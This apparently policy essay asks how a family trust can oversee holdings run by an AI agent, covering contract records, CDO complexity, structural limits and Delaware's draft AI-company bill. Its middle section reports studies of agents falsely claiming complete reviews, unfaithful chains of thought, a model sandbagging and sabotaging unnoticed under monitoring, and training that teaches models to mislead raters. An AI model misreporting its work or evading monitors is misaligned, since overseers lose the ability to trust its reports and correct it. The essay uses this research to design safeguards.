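Any such test needs reliable information about the contracts. In 2016 the US Treasury required large financial groups to keep standard records of their qualified financial contracts, a legal category that includes swaps, other derivatives and short-term loans against securities. It did so because, if the government takes over such a group, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has only until 5 p.m. on the next business day to decide which of these contracts to move to a healthy firm. It must move all of a counterparty's contracts or none.

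The group must be able to produce its records within 24 hours. The records cover each position, the net amount each counterparty owes, the legal agreements and the collateral, and they link every counterparty to its corporate parent. The trust could use the same headings for all its contracts and add the underlying asset, the end date and the notice period. It should not copy the rule's scope, because the rule covers only financial contracts and would leave a management agreement unrecorded.

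Another standard, Algorithmic Contract Types Unified Standards (ACTUS), describes contracts in a form that software can run. It sorts most financial contracts into about 30 types, each with a fixed list of terms and formulas for calculating payments. For a loan, the terms include the amount, the interest rate and the payment dates. Software can work out the payments on every loan, swap and guarantee under an assumed set of future interest rates, then add them together. A trustee could use this to find out what a two-percentage-point rise in rates would cost the trust, without relying on the agent for the answer.

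The caretaker's loan would fit one of these types easily, and the option could probably fit another. The management agreement, which matters most for control, would not fit any of them because it gives the agent discretion instead of specifying payments.

In June 2026, ClawBank and Shodai announced an agreement between two AI agents that La Nación described as a Ricardian contract, which is both a legal document and code that a machine can execute. The agents set the work, price, deadlines and conditions for accepting the result, then signed through a standard electronic signature service. Shodai's software linked the document to a program that keeps a verifiable history of each step. This account comes from the two companies, which sell the technology, and the newspaper reported no independent check. Joe Lubin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, said that agreements were becoming the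 basic unit of an economy in which humans and AI agents act as peers. He also has an interest in that future.

If the companies' account is accurate, agents may soon write contracts as quickly as they form companies, and a limit on entities alone will restrict them less. The same software could fill in a standard record whenever an agent signs something. But the trustees could have a perfect history of each contract and still not know what four contracts do together.

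### Why full disclosure may not reveal a bad structure

Even a buyer who has every document may be unable to find a trap in them. Arora, Barak and colleagues proved this in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2012) for a simplified market in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pay buyers out of a pool of loans. The seller has thousands of loans in groups of similar ones and knows which groups are worthless, or "lemons" as economists call them. The buyers know roughly how many lemons to expect, but not which groups they are.

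Suppose a CDO contains 100 loans from different groups, and each good loan has a 50% chance of default. The CDO pays a fixed sum unless more than 65 loans default. If all the loans are good, about 50 will default, and the chance of more than 65 is about 0.1%. If 30 of them are lemons, which are certain to default, that chance rises to about 45%. Lemons spread evenly over many CDOs do little harm to any of them, but a seller can ruin some CDOs by concentrating the lemons there and still sell those CDOs at full price.

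The buyers can see which loans are in which CDO. A trap would show up as a set of CDOs with unusually many loans from the same few groups. A buyer with unlimited computing power could test every possible set of groups. But if 10 groups out of 1,000 were lemons, there would be about 2.6 × 10²³ sets to test. Testing a billion sets per second, this would take more than eight million years.

The proof assumes that there is no efficient shortcut for this search, so finding one would weaken the result. The task of finding such a cluster in a network is called the densest subgraph problem. Computer scientists have found no method fast enough to solve the version that Arora and colleagues use, but nobody has proved that there isn't one.

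The damage depends on the product. The table applies the paper's formulas to 10,000 groups of loans, 200 of them lemons, which the seller packages into 1,000 CDOs with 400 loans each. It measures the cost in groups of loans. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the figures show only rough proportions.

| How the seller offers the loans | Cost of lemons if spread at random | Cost if concentrated in a trap |
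|---|---|---|
| Directly, without CDOs | 200 | No trap possible |
| CDOs that pay everything or nothing | 100 | 632 |
| CDOs whose payment falls gradually as loans default | 5 | 32 |

Packaging the loans honestly protects buyers, which is the traditional argument for CDOs. But when there is a trap, buyers of all-or-nothing CDOs lose more than the lemons would have cost them directly. The losses grow when products are stacked. In an all-or-nothing CDO that Arora and colleagues built out of other CDOs, an undetectable trap could destroy nearly all of the value.

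The paper assumes that buyers can see every sale on a public market, so the problem isn't missing information. An honest seller has no simple way to prove there is no trap, and in some versions buyers can't prove tampering even after losing their money. That makes the theory hard to test on real sales, as the paper acknowledges. The theory also assumes that good loans default independently of one another, and its results hold for very large numbers of products.

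So the proof is mainly relevant to the original 2,300 contracts, and to any hope that the trustees could accept unlimited complexity as long as the agent disclosed all of it. It doesn't mean that a trust with twelve companies and forty contracts is hiding anything, since an accountant could check those by hand.

Prescribing a contract's structure can work where disclosure fails. Zuckerman (2010) replied in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* that the trap disappears if the seller must assign assets to CDOs in a set pattern. A suitable pattern spreads any small group of assets over many CDOs, so the seller cannot concentrate the lemons in a few of them. The buyer only has to check that the seller followed the pattern, which is easy. Buyers still bear the ordinary cost of the lemons, but the seller gains little by placing them dishonestly. The method works only if each asset appears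 in fairly few CDOs.

### If a company is only a bundle of contracts

The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) that a company is a legal fiction that connects contracts among owners, managers, workers, lenders and customers. They saw little sense in asking which of these relationships are inside or outside the company. If they are right, counting entities looks arbitrary, because the trust's rental company was already a bundle of contracts and the agent only rearranged them.

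Companies do things that private contracts can't easily do. Asset partitioning, the legal separation that Hansmann and Kraakman described, binds creditors who never agreed to it. While the trust's company owned the building, the caretaker's personal creditors had no claim on it. Now he owns it, and if he causes a car accident, the injured driver may be able to claim whatever value is left after the loan is repaid. A clause in the trust's contracts with him could not prevent this, because the driver didn't sign them.

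Jensen and Meckling are still right that the boundary of a company is a poor measure of what the trustees need to understand. If the agent runs a building and the trust bears its losses, the trustees need to understand that building, whoever's name is on the deed. This is a reason to change what the rule counts but not to stop counting, just as a landlord who is unsure what makes a room can still limit how many people live in a house.

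### Comparing the remedies

**Counting controlled businesses.** The trust could count a business as an entity if the agent can direct its main decisions and the trust bears more than 25% of its gains or losses. The rule should refer to businesses instead of companies, so it covers the caretaker's building. An accountant should apply the rule and read together all contracts that share an asset or a counterparty.

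This would miss control that isn't written into a contract. A supplier that sells 90% of its output to the trust's companies will probably do what the agent asks without a management agreement. An agent could also stop at 24%, as Enron aimed for 3%, so the accountant needs the power to count a business just below the line if the arrangement seems designed to avoid the limit. Businesses that the trust doesn't direct, such as the ones behind Archegos's swaps, wouldn't count either, however much money was at stake. The trust needs a separate limit for those, perhaps 5% of its value in any one underlying asset unless two trustees approve more.

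**Limiting contract types.** The agent could be limited to a list of contracts, such as leases, plain loans, insurance, employment and purchases, each in a standard form. This would make contracts quicker to read and exclude swaps. But agents could still combine permitted contracts. A list that allowed loans, management agreements, profit-shares and options, which are all common in property deals, would allow the caretaker's arrangement. The accountant would also have to classify contracts by the payments they require, because Barclays' "certificates" would otherwise have passed as an investment.

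A short list would prevent the trust from making some useful deals. The Cato Institute argued after Enron's collapse that special purpose entities and related financing had been sound tools for managing risk since the early 1970s, and that Enron's versions hardly resembled normal practice. That is a fair objection to a permanent ban. The trustees could let the agent propose an addition to the list, then accept it if they can answer prediction questions about a sample contract.

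**Limiting conditional terms.** Contracts become harder to predict when payments depend on events. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions allow 1,024 combinations of outcomes, and twenty allow more than a million. Zuckerman lists later proofs that it can be computationally intractable to price options on other options, or to estimate how many failures a small shock will cause in a financial system. The trust could ban payments that depend on what happens under another contract. It could also ban large all-or-nothing payments, because Arora and colleagues found them much easier to exploit than gradual ones.

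A limit on conditions would not restrict a fifteen-year lease with fixed rent and no exit, because such a lease has no conditions. It could also remove conditional terms that protect the trust, such as fire insurance and break clauses. The limit should exempt insurance and any term that only gives the trust a way out.

| | Caretaker's building | Enron's Raptors | Archegos's swaps | Chinese VIEs |
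|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting controlled businesses | Covers it | Covers them | Misses them | Covers them |
| Limiting contract types | Misses it if the list permits all four contracts | Covers them | Covers them | Probably misses them |
| Limiting conditional terms | Misses it | Covers much of them | Misses them | Misses most of them |

The trust should start with counting, because it covers the most cases and lets the agent use whatever contracts a business needs. The separate limit on exposure would then cover swaps. A list of contract types is worth adding for small or inexperienced principals, who gain more from short standard documents than they lose in returns. When several contracts concern one asset, the examiner should also add a prediction question about them to the comprehension test, such as what the trust would recover if the caretaker went bankrupt.

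The new count might put the trust over its limit on the first day, because the agent has already signed 2,300 contracts with no rule limiting them. The accountant could sort them by asset and counterparty, and look first for any business in which the trust is both the main lender and the manager. The agent should then buy those businesses outright, if there is room under the limit, or give up the management rights when the contracts come up for renewal.

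## Whether an AI's explanation can replace a simple structure

The trust may have to give up profitable businesses to get back under its limits on entities, layers and contracts, and its agent could reasonably object that this sacrifices returns for no benefit. In the agent's view, an AI can answer questions about any number of companies in as much detail as a trustee wants. If she asks what would happen if the shipping business failed and gets a correct answer in ten seconds, it hardly matters to her whether that answer depends on twelve companies or 140. Similarly, patients agree to operations because a surgeon has explained them clearly, even if they couldn't follow every step.

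The argument works only if the explanation is true, covers everything that would change the trustees' decisions, and leaves them understanding the holdings instead of just feeling that they do. Someone who doesn't know the structure must also be able to check the explanation. Otherwise the trustees would have only the agent's word that it was true and complete.

### Rudin's case against added explanations

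The closest parallel is a dispute about the models that courts, hospitals and banks use to make predictions. Many of these models are "black boxes", too complicated for anyone to follow, so developers add a second, simpler model to explain the first. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that for serious decisions, developers should instead use a model that people can follow from the start.

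Rudin mainly argues that an added explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box in every case, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when. It can also give the same answer as the black box for a different reason. The news organization ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may use only facts that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

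Complicated systems also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks have a 1% chance of mistyping each one, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. If the trust's agent states ten facts about each company and gets 99% of them right, it will make about one error across 12 companies and 14 across 140. Checking every fact at five minutes each would take 10 hours for 12 companies and 117 hours for 140.

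Rudin's argument doesn't fully apply to holdings. She was writing about approximations of a computation, while the trust's property and debts exist in registers and contracts. A statement such as "The housing company owns the warehouse" can be both short and exactly right. A complete explanation of all 2,300 contracts would be about as long as the contracts, so a useful one must leave things out, but it doesn't have to include anything false.

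She also denied that simpler models are usually less accurate. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. In another case, a model with three rules predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. That evidence concerns predictions from well-organized data. A simple ownership structure may still cost the trust money, because a lender who wants its collateral in a separate company may charge more if the trust refuses.

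### Whether the explanation is true

AI models can now explain their own decisions in words, which weakens part of Rudin's case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. They asked 18 models to make judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted each model's answer in a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it.

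The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from the model that made the decision helped more than explanations from other models, even when the other models were stronger. This is good evidence that an agent's account of its reasons contains information about how it decides.

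But some explanations misled all five observers, in about 7% of cases for leading models and up to 15% for the smallest. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course and explained that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A trust agent could similarly tell the trustees that it turned down a guarantee on principle, then sign one for a different partner.

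A more basic problem is that agents misreport what they have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review, such as a billing service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs. Each set was small enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

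| Result of the review | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read at least part of every file | 366 | 32% |
| Agent missed files and disclosed this | 152 | 13% |
| Agent missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 19% |
| Agent missed files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 36% |

More than half of the final reports were therefore misleading. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. If the trust's agent reported that it had checked every contract and found no guarantees, the trustees would need evidence that it had opened every contract.

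Another AI model sorted the reports into these categories, so a few may be in the wrong row, but the researchers counted the unread files directly from the agents' logs. They did not test GPT-6 Astra, which may do better. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 679 similar complaints, or 10.3% of the cases it classified, in which users described an agent misstating its own actions. People post about failures more than successes, so this count doesn't show how often agents do it.

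False reports can also make later explanations false. An agent that resumes a long task may depend on notes from its earlier sessions, and *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a false claim in those notes can spread into later steps or another agent's work. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Over ten years, the trust's agent might sincerely repeat a mistake it made in the second year.

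### Whether anyone can read the agent's reasons

The agent's chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers, may help the trustees catch a false explanation, but it is incomplete evidence. Smyth and colleagues cite studies by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models' written reasoning left out what had driven their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, though not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds, from a review of later work, that a model's reasoning can appear faithful while omitting key factors.

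An AI's chain of thought may also be getting harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

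These results came mainly from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better overall. It received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. So Astra may well be more honest than its predecessor, but an outsider would find it harder to confirm this from its reasoning.

Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the example it set by using looped Transformers, a design that passes information repeatedly through the same layers of a network. They feared that rivals would extend the technique until people could no longer read models' reasoning at all.

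An agent's explanation is a better substitute for looking up facts about its holdings than for judging its loyalty, because outside records can confirm those facts but not the agent's motives.

### What an honest explanation can leave out

A trustee asks how much the trust owes, and the agent correctly answers $2.5 million. It doesn't mention that one of the trust's companies has also guaranteed a partner's $5 million loan. Even if the agent was honest and left out the guarantee only because she asked about debts, she still doesn't know about it. If the agent left it out so that she wouldn't object, it also deceived her.

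Models' reports mislead in different ways. When Grok-4.6 missed files in the test by Smyth and colleagues, it failed to mention the gap 66% of the time and falsely claimed a complete review 10% of the time. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned but falsely claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete runs. The researchers measured what the reports said and did not assess intent, so an undisclosed gap could be deceptive or careless.

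Deception and honest omission need different remedies. If the agent lies, an accountant can expose the false statement by comparing it with a bank's records, and the trustees can dismiss the agent. This does not work for an honest omission, because there is no false statement to find. Trustees can ask "What else should I know?", but the agent must then guess which of thousands of facts would change their minds.

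Listing everything of a given kind is safer because it removes the guessing. A grid of the 132 possible guarantees among twelve companies fits on one page, but a grid for 140 companies would have 19,460 cells, and somebody would have to choose which ones to show the trustees. A simple structure lets the agent give a complete answer that people can read.

A related problem is that a vague explanation can sound right even when it is false. Rudin describes pictures that highlight the parts of a photograph an image-recognition model is using. For one photograph, the highlights looked essentially the same whether they were meant to explain the label "Siberian husky" or the label "transverse flute". Similarly, an agent could say, "We keep the shipping business separate to protect the buildings," and this would sound equally sensible whether or not the housing company guarantees the shipping company's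 debts. A trustee can test an explanation by asking what would make it false.

### Whether the trustees understand it

A fluent explanation may convince trustees without improving their judgment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a political position, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters. In the fourth experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

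The advantage seemed to come from the amount of information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants also couldn't tell when a speaker was inaccurate. The share of false claims barely correlated with their sense that the speaker had made things up, and their sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

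The researchers told these systems to persuade, while the trustees would ask their agent to explain, and the participants were online volunteers with no ledger to consult. But an agent seeking approval for a purchase also has a reason to persuade, and a trustee's feeling that she has learned a lot is poor evidence that she has. The trust could limit a proposal to one page and let the trustees open further detail themselves. The participants' opinions moved most of the way back within five to ten months, so the trustees might also wait before approving something important, although the study doesn't show whether a week would help.

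Studies of AI advice also suggest that explanations may not help people judge whether an answer is correct. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made users more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who had received a wrong prediction from an AI chose correctly 34% of the time both before and after they read its explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 65% to 62%. The study was small, so this slight fall may be due to chance, but the explanations did not visibly help.

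People may treat an AI's explanation as a sign of competence and not examine its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes this argument and cites a study in which people handled an AI's mistakes best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. The paper recommends making users do some checking, for example by asking them why the AI might be wrong.

Explanations can help when they direct people to evidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that when people answered questions with AI help, explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. In Wu and colleagues' earlier results, a graph of an agent's steps also improved users' understanding of its work. The trustees should therefore use explanations, but judge them by how well people then do on the comprehension test.

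### Whether a newcomer can check it

Some experiments suggest that training can make the problem worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. People had three minutes to judge a model's answers about long stories. Under one version of the training, their approval rose by 9.4 percentage points, but the answers were barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 47% to 70%. On programming tasks, with ten minutes for each program, it rose from 30% to 48%.

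Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that these figures come from a flawed setup. They found that the stories in the experiment were cut so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed for a correct answer. The automated judge that scored answers during training had no access to the stories. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the sign of misleading behavior disappeared.

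They retested only one setting and used no human judges. The misleading behavior also disappeared when they used the newer model but kept the stories short, so the missing text can't be the whole cause. Still, the original experiment is now weak evidence about ordinary training. It is more useful as a warning about what the trustees should reward, because trustees who rate explanations without looking at the records can reward only how convincing an explanation sounds.

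*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes another experiment, in which researchers trained a large model to write answers that someone else could check. The large model solved grade-school math problems, and a much smaller model judged the solutions. The large model alternated between two roles, earning rewards in one for correct solutions that convinced the judge and in the other for wrong solutions that did. The researchers trained the small model to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, then repeated the cycle.

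When the researchers rewarded the large model only for correct answers, it became accurate, but its solutions grew so strange that people given 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes. Training against the small judge produced solutions that people could check more quickly and accurately. That model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers called a "legibility tax". Requiring explanations that people can check may therefore make an agent less capable, so the agent can't offer them in place of structural limits as if they had no drawbacks.

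The method depended on known correct answers. The trust has such answers for questions about ownership and debt, but not for whether a new venture is worth its complications. Arithmetic problems are also short enough to check in under a minute. In a group of companies, how much work checking takes depends on what the agent claims.

| Agent's statement | To check it with 12 companies | To check it with 140 companies |
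|---|---|---|
| The housing company owns the warehouse | Search the land register once | Search the land register once |
| The shipping company owes the bank $700,000 | Ask the bank | Ask the bank |
| None of our companies guarantees an outsider's debt | Search the contracts of 12 companies | Search the contracts of 140 companies |
| No company's failure would bring down another | Work through 12 failures | Work through 140 failures and their effects on one another |

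A newcomer can check the first two statements however large the group is. The last two, which the trustees most need when deciding whether to leave, describe the whole group. An explanation cannot fully replace a simple structure, mainly because an AI can write either kind of statement in a second, but a larger structure takes more work to check.

### Making explanations safer

Every factual statement in an explanation should link to its evidence, as the figures on the monthly pages do. The trustees' software could mark statements without links as the agent's opinion. The accountant must still open some links, because models can cite the wrong document for a correct figure. She should check every link to a large debt or guarantee and a random sample of perhaps 59 others, as with the questions in the comprehension test.

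A second AI model, from another developer, could read the ledger and outside records, answer the same questions without seeing the first model's explanation, and list any disagreements for the accountant. It should also suggest questions the trustees haven't asked, which would help with honest omissions. If each model missed an important guarantee 10% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it only 1% of the time. But if half of those misses came from documents that confuse every model, both would miss it about 5% of the time.

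The second AI should be a different model from the first. Kirchner and colleagues found that training worked badly when the judge was the same size as the model it was judging. They suspected that a deceptive model could more easily predict the mistakes of a judge similar to itself, though they couldn't rule out poor settings as the cause. A much weaker judge also failed. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations of its decisions are more informative than another model's explanations of them, so the trustees should use the second AI mainly to check facts.

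**Planted errors.** The accountant could put false statements into copies of the agent's explanations to see whether the trustees notice. Researchers already test AI systems and investigators in similar ways. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recreated a model from an exercise in which four teams investigated an AI that its developers had trained to conceal an objective. Neither that exercise nor the test by Smyth and colleagues involved owners reading about their own money, so the trust would have to find out what works.

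The test needs several precautions:

- The trustees agree to it in advance, and the accountant corrects every planted error before they make a decision.
- The accountant never changes the real ledger.
- The agent doesn't know which explanations contain planted errors.
- Some planted errors are omissions, such as a missing guarantee.
- Some explanations contain no planted errors, so that a trustee can't pass by objecting to everything.

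Smyth and colleagues checked that a model reading only the relevant files could find each planted defect, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it. The accountant should run the same check with a colleague, because an error that nobody could find can't be used to test the trustees.

The results can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If the trustees catch eight of ten planted errors, they are finding about 80%. If they also find four real errors, there were probably about five in total (4 ÷ 0.8), so about one probably remains. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones, and it is imprecise because the numbers are small. Even a trustee who catches 27 of 30 planted errors could have a true detection rate as low as 76%, at 95% confidence. The accountant should therefore combine several months of results before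 the trust relies on them.

### What supports a large company's summaries

Owners of large companies already rely on explanations. A shareholder in a bank with 2,000 subsidiaries reads an annual report, if anything, and the bank's directors read summaries prepared by others. It can still be fair to demand more from an AI agent than from a chief executive, because those summaries are backed by other protections, most of which the trust lacks unless it creates them.

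| Protection | Large listed company | Family trust |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | An outside auditor examines a sample of the underlying records | Only if the trustees hire an accountant |
| Personal liability | Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison | The agent cannot go to prison |
| Other sources | Employees, lenders and analysts may notice a problem | The agent holds most of the information |
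| Exit | A shareholder can usually sell within a day | Selling may take months |
| Spread of risk | A shareholder can own small stakes in many companies | The holdings may be most of the family's money |

These protections sometimes fail. Enron had an outside auditor and published accounts, but its investors still lost nearly everything. Large companies are evidence that people can own things they don't understand in detail, provided that others can check those things and the owners can leave easily, but not that an explanation alone is enough.

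The comparison with surgery has a similar weakness. A surgeon can lose their license, works alongside colleagues and has a record of earlier patients. An operation also ends, while the trust's companies and contracts continue after the agent has explained them. If the trustees dismiss the agent or its developer withdraws the model, the trustees still have the structure but can no longer ask the agent to explain it.

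### When an explanation can relax a limit

Good explanations are most useful for companies that are numerous but nearly identical. Suppose the trust has filled its twelve places and wants six more rental companies, each owned directly by the trust, with one building, one loan, a standard lease and no guarantees. The agent could explain all six on one page, and a newcomer could check that page against six land records, six letters from lenders and the companies' contracts. The trustees could sell one company without affecting the others.

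The trustees could reasonably raise the entity limit to 18 for these companies, one year at a time, if four conditions are met: the accountant finds no errors in her sample of links; the second AI finds no unlisted debts or guarantees; at least two trustees catch 27 of 30 planted errors and still pass the comprehension test; and an accountant who has never worked for the trust can check the new companies in a day. During the comprehension test, trustees could use the second AI's explanations, but they would have to open the linked record before relying on any answer.

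A joint venture with a guarantee and an option to buy should not qualify, however well the agent explains it, because its effects depend on other companies and contracts. An explanation is also no reason to relax the ledger requirement or the limits on the time and cost of unwinding. The accountant needs the ledger to check the explanation, and the trustees need to be able to leave if the explanation is wrong.

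If the trustees later fail a planted-error test, the agent should stop adding companies at once and have six months to sell or close the extra ones. The rule should state the scores an explanation must meet, without naming a model or permanently banning the practice. Models may become more truthful, or their reasoning may become harder to read, so the trustees can adjust the limit to match the latest results.

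## Checking current proposals for AI-run companies against the requirement

Delaware's legislature may soon vote on whether an AI agent can run a company of its own. Neither the draft bill nor a recent academic alternative, the Algorithmic Corporation, would ensure that owners understand what such a company holds, but the family trust could use parts of both.

### The status of Delaware's bill

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the AIC, a company with one owner (the "member") and an AI agent as its manager. AICs would begin in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a state committee chooses among applicants and can exempt them from particular rules. The Secretary of State would chair the committee and run the trial day to day.

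*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill, and linked to a draft from June. The draft's heading names the 153rd General Assembly, whose session ended on 1 July, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (2026). The legislature returns in January 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house.

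Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that every AIC must have guardrails encoded into it before it starts work. No clause in the June draft requires this, though the text may still change.

### How many companies one owner can have

Section 81-401 allows each AIC only one member, or owner, but the trustees need a limit on how many companies each owner can have. Section 8005(f) comes closer, since it requires a separate application for each "innovation", or new way of using an AI agent in business. But no clause limits how many applications an owner can make or how many AICs it can have.

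Cost would discourage some owners from forming many AICs. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax and keep a minimum amount of cash set by the Secretary of State. An owner with 140 AICs would owe $140,000 a year in tax and, if the minimum were $50,000, would have to keep $7 million in cash. A trust with $10 million would probably stop forming AICs long before it had 140.

Using ordinary subsidiaries avoids these costs. Section 81-204 lets an AIC do anything "necessary or convenient" for its stated purpose, and the draft doesn't forbid it from forming LLCs. A single approved AIC with a broad enough purpose could therefore own the trust's other 139 entities.

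Section 8007(b) might even encourage this. It allows an AIC to test its innovation only with a counterparty, which the draft defines as an entity, and an individual is not an entity. Read literally, the section would prevent an AIC from renting a flat to an individual tenant as part of its test. The agent might respond by leasing the whole building to an ordinary LLC, which would then rent out the flats. The drafters may not have intended this, since another section specifies where counterparties should send consumer complaints.

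### Two AICs with an LLC between them

Section 81-201(a), which forbids an AIC to be the member of another AIC, limits depth much less than it first appears to.

The family trust could not own an AIC directly. Only a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, LLC or statutory trust (a business form that owners register with the state) may apply to join the trial. An ordinary family trust is none of these, so it would have to form something like an LLC to own the AIC. That would put the AIC at the second layer, where the trustees' rule would stop it from owning any companies.

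The ban also doesn't mention indirect ownership. An AIC could apparently own an LLC that owns another AIC.

| Depth below the trust | Entity | Owner that its public certificate must name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First LLC | None |
| 2 | First AIC | First LLC |
| 3 | Second LLC | None |
| 4 | Second AIC | Second LLC |

On a literal reading of the draft, each further AIC would add two layers. But a court might extend the ban to indirect ownership, because otherwise a cheap LLC would be enough to avoid it.

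The committee could block the chain when the second LLC applied, because it can ask for any information, attach conditions or refuse. The first AIC would also need a stated purpose that covered owning the second LLC, since the state can suspend an owner whose AIC acts outside its purpose. But the draft's list of questions for applicants has no question about who owns them, so the committee might approve the chain without knowing about it.

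Outsiders would be even less likely to notice. An AIC's public certificate must name its member, but an LLC's certificate need not name its owners, according to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib), which proposes the Algorithmic Corporation. Section 8011 also exempts the application records from public-records requests.

The draft handles partial ownership better. A member must own the whole AIC and can only sell it whole, so an AIC can't become one of the 51%-owned companies in a chain that separates control from economic share, though the companies it owns still could.

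### Records of what the agent did

Section 81-301(c) requires the AI manager to document every action in a signed record, and section 81-705 lets the member see any record the AIC keeps. The state can also audit records about the trial. These are advantages over the trust's original arrangement.

However, a list of actions doesn't show current holdings and obligations as a ledger would. An agent that took 2,000 actions a day would produce about 1.46 million records in a 24-month test, the maximum length. A trustee could find the entry for a guarantee the agent signed on 3 March, but to learn how much the trust had guaranteed in total, she would have to find every such entry and check which guarantees had ended.

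The draft sets no standard format for actions or accounts. Section 81-407(b), which governs when an AIC may pay money to its owner, accepts any accounting method that is reasonable in the circumstances. Two AICs with the same owner could therefore value similar buildings differently. The draft doesn't require an accountant to compare the records with a bank's. The signature can be any electronic symbol that someone attaches to authenticate a record, so it need not reveal later changes to the record.

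Subsidiaries leave another gap. The member's right covers records that the AIC maintains, but a subsidiary LLC may keep its own. The trustees might have to order the agent to collect those records, and so would depend on the agent again.

### What the owner has to understand

Section 8006(e) comes closest to a comprehension test. Before approving an application, the committee must decide whether it shows that the applicant has "an adequate understanding of the innovation" and a sufficient plan to monitor and end it. The committee makes this assessment before the AIC owns anything, and no clause requires anyone to repeat it. The assessment also concerns how the applicant will use the agent, so an owner could fully understand how an agent chooses rental buildings and still not know, a year later, which buildings secure a loan.

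The operating agreement, the AIC's internal rulebook, is similarly limited. It must summarize the agent's "structure, abilities, and training", but it doesn't have to describe the holdings.

Another provision gives owners a practical reason to understand their companies. If an AIC loses its manager, section 81-301(d) gives the member 30 days to appoint a new AI agent and requires the member to run the business in the meantime. Trustees who had never followed the holdings would have to pay lenders and negotiate with tenants. In the comprehension test, the examiner could ask the trustees what they would have to do in their first week without the agent.

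The capital rules give owners a second reason to know what an AIC owns and owes. An AIC is "adequately capitalized" only if it can pay its debts on time, holds the minimum cash, and has assets worth more than its liabilities plus that minimum, among other conditions. Liabilities include contingent ones, such as a guarantee that the AIC may never have to pay. Some of an owner's protection from lawsuits depends on the AIC being adequately capitalized, and an owner who doesn't know about a guarantee can't tell whether it is.

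### Closing an AIC

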